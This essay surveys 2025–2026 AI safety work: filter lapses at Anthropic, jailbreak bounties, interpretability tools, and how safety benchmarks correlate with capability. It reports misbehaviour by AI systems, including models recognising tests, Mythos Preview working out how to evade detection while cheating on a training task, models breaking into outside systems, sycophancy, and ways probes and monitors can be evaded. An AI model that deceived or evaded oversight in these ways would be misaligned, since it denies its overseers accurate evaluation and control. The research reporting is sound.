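In the most serious failure on record, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running for the contractors who rate its models' answers, so no one needed to defeat a classifier. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges without the filters from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had hired and vetted these contractors, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped a would-be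 attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records of flagged conversations.

Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found a few dual-use conversations but no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

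In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off this access the day it found out.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls an eleven-month gap in filtering that also disabled record-keeping a serious incident, whatever the outcome. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the newsletter writer thezvi says that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had bypassed them instead. Laboratory block rates do not measure this risk, because they are calculated with the filter switched on.

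thezvi also doubts that universal jailbreaks deserve so much of the attention. Anthropic, like OpenAI, relies on the argument that a novice needs repeated help. thezvi replies that an attacker may be stuck on one or two steps, in which case a single good answer could make the difference. Both may be right about different people. A novice has many gaps to fill, while a trained biologist may have only one, and the bounties mainly test for the kind of failure that would help the novice.

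Another of thezvi's complaints is that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's own methods. The automated system announced in October partly addresses this, but Anthropic compared it with bounty hunters, not with the institute.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Two releases in 2026 show how filters affect what a company decides to sell. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap in capability over its earlier models. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

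Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to Project Glasswing's members with its cybersecurity filters lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

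Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Fable 5 switched to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it did so for most questions about biology and chemistry. When a journalist asked "What is protein?", Fable 5 passed the question to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Participants in an outside bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

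On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the researchers had only got through requests in the "safety margin", which the filter blocks although they are unlikely to be dangerous. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, so the fix inconveniences ordinary customers, although by Anthropic's account the weakness had given attackers nothing new.

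In August, responding to pressure in the other direction, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of switches by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, including those about virology and toxicology, but doesn't report how many it misses. Some of the reduction probably came from a more accurate classifier, which adds no risk, and some from a narrower definition of what to block, which does add risk.

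Filters can also serve a company's competitive interests. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden limits on help with developing rival language models. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's estimate that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. The company argued that the limits avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and within days Anthropic replaced the hidden limits by openly switching these requests to the older model. Slowing competitors might reduce risk by the logic of differential progress, but it would be profitable even if it did not reduce risk.

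### Lower risk or a riskier release?

The filters may have lowered risk compared with releasing the same model unfiltered. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the filter works, an attacker who asks Fable 5 about a dangerous subject gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that, with one exception, the misuse it had disrupted since December 2025 involved its less powerful models, which is largely what one would expect if the filters were working. But Fable 5 was on sale for only part of that time, and the report includes only misuse that the company noticed.

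The opposing case is that the filters led to the release, as in the dangerous valley, because Anthropic was keeping such a model from the public before it had them. Anthropic's own explanation supports this. It said that starting with a very broad biology filter let it sell Fable 5 while it worked on a better filter, and that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the comparison. Let the risk of misuse be 1 if the model stays restricted and 100 if the company sells it to everyone unfiltered. A filter that removes 95% of the risk brings the second figure down to 5. The filtered release is then twenty times safer than an unfiltered one and five times more dangerous than no general release. If *q* is the chance that the company would have released the model unfiltered, the expected risk without the filter is

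100*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 99*q*

This is more than 5 whenever *q* is above about 4%. So the filter lowers expected risk unless the company was almost certain to hold the model back. If the filter removes only 70% of the risk, it lowers expected risk only when *q* is above about 29%.

Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview suggests that *q* was low for the company that month. It is less likely that *q* would have stayed low for years, with customers asking for the model and rivals catching up. According to the post on ai.rud.is, one freely available model, GLM 5.3, is already as capable as Mythos 5. If so, restricting or filtering Mythos 5 prevents less misuse than the example assumes.

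The calculation also includes only the subjects that the filters cover. Anthropic noted that the general release of Fable 5 had created new ways for the model's own behaviour to cause harm. A classifier that screens for questions about pathogens would not prevent that harm, but without the classifier Fable 5 might not have been generally released in June.

Most plausibly, the filters slightly increased the risk from misuse in the summer of 2026 by bringing the release forward, but they will reduce it over the longer period in which some company would have sold a model this capable anyway. That reduction depends on developers keeping the filters strict and switched on after the launch publicity has passed.

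## Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools work on what happens inside a model, while refusals and filters deal with the text that goes in or comes out. For each token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which hold the intermediate results that lead to its answer. As *how interpretability can be impactful* explains, researchers originally hoped to inspect a finished model and discard it before deployment if it had learned the wrong objective. This could catch a model that had only learned to look well behaved, but the inspection would have to cover the whole model, since the fault could be in any part.

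### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one thing in the activations, such as a sign that the model is making something up. Researchers label some examples, collect the model's activations on them, and find weights that separate the two groups. For an activation *h*, the probe calculates

*p* = σ( *w* · *h* + *b* )

where *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability, as it does in RLHF. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 1.5, 0.5 and 3, with weights of 2, −1 and 0 and a constant of −1. The sum is 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 82%. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

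The Anthropic weapons filter that uses the least compute starts with a probe of this kind, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants to use similar probes as a first check for sabotage and deception by AI agents. Product teams can use the same method to catch made-up facts, and researchers have already built probes that do this well.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, and the pattern it finds may accompany deception without contributing to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this gap between correlation and cause among the limits of probes. A pattern found in one dataset also may not hold in another. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how researchers in 2021 found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept until they tried a different dataset.

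Sparse autoencoders are for cases where researchers don't know what to look for. A single neuron often seems to do several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, each zero or positive, and then uses the list to build a copy of the activation, *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises

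‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises active features. Each activation is therefore represented by a few features, with nearly all the rest at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels.

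Safety teams can search the labelled features for signs of a hidden motive, and product teams can use them to study how models write. For example, researchers ran open models on other models' answers, examined the features, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious compared with its rivals.

Steering changes activations instead of reading them. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one activation from the other to get a direction *v*. They then replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, using a positive α to strengthen what the direction represents and a negative α to suppress it. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the direction probably represents something the model uses, which a probe alone cannot establish. A safety team can use steering to make a model less likely to treat a prompt as a test, and a product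 team can use it to make a chatbot less wordy. *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* applies both reading and steering to hallucination, a daily problem for customers, and to power-seeking, which few customers have noticed.

### Turning activations into text

All these tools give researchers numbers or labels to interpret, while newer methods produce sentences. *LatentQA* and *Activation Oracles* (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. This training requires examples with known correct answers, which nobody has for questions about what a model is concealing.

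Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for such a list. They made two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to work out the activation. Training minimises the average of

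‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first taught it to turn activations into summaries of the text that had produced them. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% after the summaries alone.

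Nothing in that formula requires the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model had started the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model dropped "rabbit" and rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

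The safety results are more important. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would destroy files while programming, 16% of descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use of the chatbot. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed. But measured suspicion was higher in tests than in ordinary use, as we would expect if the descriptions were accurate, and rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered it.

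Anthropic also tested the new tool on a version of Claude that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors with the tool identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had caused it. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. That is a large improvement, though auditors with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

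The same tool helped fix an ordinary product fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Customers would have complained about this bug, but would never have known about the unspoken suspicion.

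Fluent descriptions of a model's activations can be wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the 2002 Directors Guild awards, for which a verbaliser might name the wrong host or report only that there was a ceremony. A reader can check such details against the original text, but that doesn't work for false statements about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

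A good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can apparently distinguish one activation from others without accurately describing what it represents.

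### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The best-known case of interpretability changing a safety assessment did not require these newer tools. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. It misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test.

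Henry reports that Anthropic's researchers next looked for directions in the activations that might carry this suspicion. They derived some from the difference between a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. When they steered the model away from these directions, it voiced suspicion less often, and with some directions it also began to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior was at most 8–9%, and between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering in random directions had neither effect, so merely disturbing the model was probably not the cause.

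Zero in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the lower results after steering may not reflect a real difference from the original zero. The highest result is also the best of several attempts, and selecting results this way tends to exaggerate an effect. The study does establish fairly well that Anthropic could not take the original zero at face value.

This evidence does not establish that the model was scheming. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. A model that behaves well only when reminded is still a worry, because real situations may contain no reminder, but it is less alarming than one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Even after steering, the model did no worse than its predecessor.

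This study is about as clear an example of safety work as the field offers, because it bears directly on the risk from a system's own actions and no customer would pay for it. However, it affected risk indirectly, by giving Anthropic a more accurate answer to a question about a release. That reduces risk only if the company would have changed its plans had the findings been worse.

### The rocket analogy

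Critics of interpretability compare it to the space race. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and the moon was presumably the more inspiring goal for the engineers. The critics argue that interpretability researchers similarly believe they are doing pure safety work, while AI companies get better tools for finding a model's inefficiencies and making the next one more capable.

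The history also supports a weaker version of the analogy. Satellites were very useful for spying and guiding weapons, but spacesuits and life-support systems had almost no military value. Few people could have predicted which parts of the space programme would matter to the army. If interpretability is similar, some of it will help capability research a great deal and some not at all, and researchers will be poor at predicting which.

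The critics' main documented case is Hyena, a language-model design from 2023. Standard models use a mechanism called attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Hyena was an attempt to avoid that growth, and its designers said benchmarks from interpretability research helped guide their work. Hyena did not replace the standard design, but the critics were worried about interpretability research helping to make models more efficient.

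A more recent finding could be used in the same way. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raises its prediction error by only 2.9%. Safety researchers would then have fewer activations to examine, and engineers might be able to save computation by building a model that skips the weak ones. That saving isn't automatic, since a model normally has to compute an activation before anyone can tell that it is weak.

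Interpretability can also help AI companies without making models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, hopes that it will let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. He also notes that many businesses do not use AI in high-stakes finance or safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. If interpretability removed that obstacle, companies would sell AI for tasks where mistakes do the most harm. That could be good if the tools really showed that a system was safe, but it would be dangerous if they only produced convincing explanations.

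Defenders of interpretability reply that few such cases are known. Interpretability research contributed some useful tests to Hyena, but it is not clear that it contributed the design itself. AI companies also have easier ways to improve a model. The Google DeepMind team warns that using activations in training has to compete with "just get better data", which is very hard to beat. This is discouraging for safety applications, but it also limits the danger. The shortage of known cases is only modest evidence, though, because companies rarely publish how they train their best models.

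The defenders also reply that nobody can reliably detect deception from text alone, so researchers have to learn to read models' activations. This is a good argument for the research, as long as nobody expects certainty from it. Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero by training models and designing inputs to evade it, although they needed access to the probe or control over the training. Developers can also weaken a probe by accident if they penalise a model whenever the probe detects deception, because the model may learn to deceive in a way that the probe misses.

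### Whether to publish

One argument for keeping interpretability findings private is that published findings reach every capability team in the world, while the safety researchers who need them are few enough to share them among themselves. Another, specific to monitoring, is that AI models learn from public text, so a future model may know how its monitors work.

One reason to publish interpretability tools is that outsiders find mistakes in them. Anthropic released code and trained natural language autoencoders for several open models in May 2026, and by October other researchers had published work on the faults of such tools. Secrecy would also have gained little time, because Chalnev had independently arrived at nearly the same method. Much of this research takes place inside AI companies, so keeping a finding internal hides it from academics and regulators but not from the company's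 own capability researchers.

Guest and colleagues' suggestion to share some findings selectively works best for independent groups, and for results that mainly explain how to make models learn more efficiently. It works poorly for methods that mainly detect concealment. These methods need as many hostile tests as possible before anyone relies on them, and a company has little reason to organise such tests for a tool that already makes its models look safe.

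### Two changes of direction

By 2025, the concern about capabilities competed with a concern that interpretability might not be useful enough for anyone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful.

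The team then tried practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from understandable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when it tried to make models forget chosen knowledge. Nanda concluded that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

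In December 2025 the team announced a turn to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). It stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safety of very advanced AI. For each problem, it looks for a proxy task that can be measured on current models and where success would be evidence of progress. Nanda's favourite example is the Sonnet 4.5 study, in which subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts achieved more than years of ambitious work. He had already said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

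The team now also aims to explain individual incidents. If a model inserts a security flaw into the software that monitors it, the developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because each calls for a different response. Gathering evidence about one action is much easier than proving that a model is safe in general.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, after finding it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. One of his reasons is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported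 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is demand within Anthropic, where the team has helped investigate why models broke into outside systems in 2026.

Anthropic now also builds monitors for its products on tools that translate activations into text. As recently as May, the company said its autoencoders required too much compute for large-scale monitoring. The autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

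Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once people judge interpretability by practical results, only projects that beat simpler methods will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. Other critics point out that Newton and Darwin could not have named the applications of their theories in advance. The usual reply is that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that greatly reducing risk doesn't require a complete theory of intelligence.

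New evidence also suggests that full understanding may be closer than the two companies believe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits an old image model. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He now thinks that people can understand most neurons even in language models with trillions of parameters. But the figures for the largest models come from preliminary audits, nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the finding applies to their closed models, and Cammarata works for Goodfire, which has an interest in the answer. Even if people understood each neuron, they would still have to work out how billions of them combine to produce a decision.

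### Closer to risk reduction or to debugging?

So far, the turn to near-term usefulness has brought interpretability research closer to both reducing catastrophic risk and improving products. During its checks on Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the same tool to find the model's unspoken suspicion and to trace its stray Russian. The Google DeepMind team goes further. It would prefer work that makes models safer, but it also welcomes work that users rely on in production, even without a clear account of how it would make advanced AI safer, because users provide honest feedback. That policy could easily pull research towards faults that customers report and away from those they cannot report because the model conceals them.

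Anthropic's stated reasons for this work mostly concern concealed faults. Its short horizon also makes sense for reducing risk if very dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, since a complete theory would come too late. The horizon alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the work serves to reduce catastrophic risk or to make products more useful.

A better test of interpretability tools is whether they catch dangerous behaviour that other monitors miss. Suppose a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning misses 10 out of 100 sabotage attempts, and one that reads activations misses 40. If the two fail independently, only 4 attempts get past both. But if the second misses the same 10 as the first, it adds nothing. Nanda's case for interpretability as one layer of defence among several depends on the failures being at least partly independent. A developer could measure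 this by planting sabotage and comparing which attempts each monitor misses, preferably with agents trained to evade them.

The effect on risk also depends on what a company does after its tools find something. Using autoencoders, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was internally working out how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task. A finding like that reduces risk if the developer retrains the model, restricts it or delays its release. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to make such a costly decision. The tools may therefore help most when they lead investigators to evidence in the model's behavior. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, steering made the model visibly misbehave, so others did not have to trust the researchers' reading of its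 activations.

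## What safety benchmarks measure

Companies usually cite benchmark scores when they announce that a new model is safer than the last one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test capabilities, such as mathematics or medicine, and others test safety qualities, such as honesty or resistance to misuse. A rising safety score is only evidence of safety work if greater capability alone would not have raised it. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, published the first large study of how closely safety scores correlate with capability scores.

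### From a table of scores to a correlation

The researchers ran 26 chat models with published weights on 12 capability benchmarks. They put the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The result is a list of weights *w*, one for each benchmark, and the capability score of model *i* is

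capability score = *Bᵢ₁w₁* + *Bᵢ₂w₂* + … + *Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂*

If there were only two benchmarks, and models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and two above on the second would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 2, or about 2.1. With twelve benchmarks, those that correlate most strongly with the rest get more weight. The resulting score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among the chat models.

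For each safety benchmark, the researchers reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then calculated the capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. It compares only the order of the models. If there are *n* models and no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

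ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

A value of 1, or 100%, means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table below uses the real capability scores of five of the models and invented scores on two safety tests.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Test A (rank) | Test B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1) | 82 (2) | 40 (5) |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2) | 85 (1) | 55 (2) |
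| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 60 (3) | 48 (4) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 51 (4) | 70 (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 30 (5) | 52 (3) |

On Test A, only the top two models swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On Test B, Σ*d*² is 30 and the correlation is −50%. If the Test A pattern held for other models, a developer could expect a better score on that test just by training a larger model.

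For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers counted correlations below 40% as low. When they replaced the capability scores with estimates of the computing power used to train each model, they got similar results for most tests.

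### Which tests follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow general capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by an AI model | 78.7% |
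| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round the refusal | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

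GPQA can be counted as a safety benchmark because it was designed to provide questions hard enough for experiments in scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The questions suit such experiments, but a model's score on them measures only how well it answers science questions.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlate with model capability. AdvGLUE, a test of "adversarial robustness", adds typos, paraphrases and other distortions to an ordinary language test. Its correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary test, so the distortions made almost no difference to which models did well. Jailbreak tests also measure adversarial robustness, but more capable models did no better on them.

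The same benchmark can contain both kinds of test. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks some questions that the accompanying passage answers and some that it doesn't. The correlation with general capabilities was −37.3% when the passage lacked the answer and 76.8% when it contained it. BBQ includes the questions with answers in the passage for comparison, since they mostly test reading comprehension. Ren, Basart and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for nevertheless reporting scores on those questions as evidence of safety.

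More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge, such as recognising what people consider wrong, but not on tests of ethical conduct. For example, they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers suggest this distinction cautiously and advise checking how closely each new test correlates with capability, because they found that plausible arguments about which safety properties are separate from capability were often wrong.

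The result for WMDP is true almost by definition, because WMDP is a knowledge exam on which a lower score counts as safer. It still matters for judging a new model, because the increase in capability that improves a TruthfulQA score also tends to give the model more knowledge that an attacker could use. A company that reports only the TruthfulQA score can truthfully call its model safer on that test while the danger of misuse grows.

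### Calibration and the Brier score

A well-calibrated model knows how much to trust its own answers. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. This could help people decide when to check a system's work. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, so a lower score is better. If *c* is the model's confidence in an answer and *a*(*c*) is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, the score for being right or wrong splits into two parts:

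Brier score = average of ( *a*(*c*) − *c* )² + average of *a*(*c*)( 1 − *a*(*c*) )

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement. Refinement is small when the model's answers at each level of confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A highly accurate model can therefore get a good Brier score even if it is badly calibrated.

Suppose two models each report a fixed confidence for every answer. The first reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. The second reports 99% but is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.0081 and its refinement term is 0.09, so its Brier score is about 0.098. The overconfident model gets a much better (lower) score, although a user who trusted its stated confidence would expect one error in a hundred answers and get ten.

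Ren, Basart and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used only the square root of the score's calibration part. They found nearly the same two correlations for image classifiers. Measuring calibration separately also showed that chat models were worse calibrated than their base models, a fault that can't be seen from accuracy.

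The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, since the refinement part then changes little. It works less well for ranking different models, because it also reflects differences in their accuracy. Researchers could agree not to use it for such rankings, but Ren, Basart and colleagues think these agreements rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular, and would prefer a measure that leaves accuracy out.

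### "Business alignment"

By 2024, researchers commonly measured alignment by how much people, or AI models standing in for them, liked a model's answers. *Safetywashing*'s sharpest criticism is that this replaces human values with preferences, and then general preferences with preferences about tasks that businesses pay for, such as summarising documents and completing code. A model that does these tasks better counts as better aligned. *Safetywashing* calls the result "business alignment".

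The phrase comes from a list of arguments for and against alignment research, all of which the paper calls dubious without measurements. The measurements support it as a criticism of the benchmarks. MT-Bench asks 80 multi-part questions, and Chatbot Arena lets users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both reward a model for being clever as well as cooperative, and the correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% are about what one would expect between two capability tests. A company can therefore improve its alignment scores without making a catastrophe less likely.

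The criticism is weaker against alignment as a goal. People who worry about misaligned AI mainly worry about cases where a system's aims conflict with those of the people in charge. Such conflicts hardly arise when a user asks for a summary. The benchmarks omit these cases, so a high correlation with capability doesn't show whether greater capability will resolve them. Ren, Basart and colleagues agree that existing alignment benchmarks omit them, but conclude that it is unclear what makes preference alignment a distinct safety problem. It seems better to conclude that researchers need other tests.

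### What the correlation leaves open

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study's companion forum post, drew some good objections. One commenter argued that a correlation across models describes how AI has progressed so far and is weak evidence about the benchmark. Newer models are more capable, but they have also had more safety work, and either could explain a better score. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive with no change to its questions. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation on purpose by choosing which models to include.

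One of the authors accepted most of this, agreeing that the correlations do not establish causes, depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and may not hold for future models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and suggested comparing models trained with similar methods. The authors had already noticed such a change in TruthfulQA, which seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models than it later became.

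Jailbreak resistance may be changing in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resisted a fixed set of biology attacks far better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably because of its safety training. Researchers who compared many such pairs would find that jailbreak resistance rises with capability, and might wrongly classify jailbreak tests as another measure of general ability.

Another commenter asked about the size of the gains. A high correlation means that more capable models rank higher, but not by how much. If the best and worst models differ by half a point, nobody can claim much progress by building a bigger model, and a good safety technique would stand out. The author agreed that the paper should have discussed this more fully.

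The greatest limitation of a capabilities correlation as evidence of what a technique does is that it compares different models, not the same model with and without the technique. In the InstructGPT study, for example, raters preferred a small tuned model to the far larger GPT-3. Human preference follows capability across models, so someone who knew only that correlation might have wrongly attributed the gain to capability. A controlled experiment, like OpenAI's comparison of two versions of one small model with different refusal training, measures the technique's effect directly.

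A property that improves with general capability may be just as important for safety as one that doesn't. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can delete the wrong files, and better understanding prevents this. A high correlation with capability is a reason to expect companies to improve the property anyway, which may leave less for outside researchers to add.

A low correlation does not show that a test is good, because a benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in twenty. The weaker negative correlations for jailbreak tests are therefore hard to distinguish from no relationship. The actual uncertainty is larger, because eight of the 26 models came from one family, Qwen-1.5. The correlations for sycophancy and weapons knowledge are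 strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Separating honesty from knowledge

Several of the same researchers then tried to build a test on which greater capability would not raise a model's score. TruthfulQA mostly measures truthfulness, or whether a model's statements match the facts, so a model can do well by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty, or whether the statements match what the model believes. The researchers gave a model a reason to say something false, such as having to write a press statement for a client. They then asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way to establish what it believed, and counted a lie if its statement contradicted that belief.

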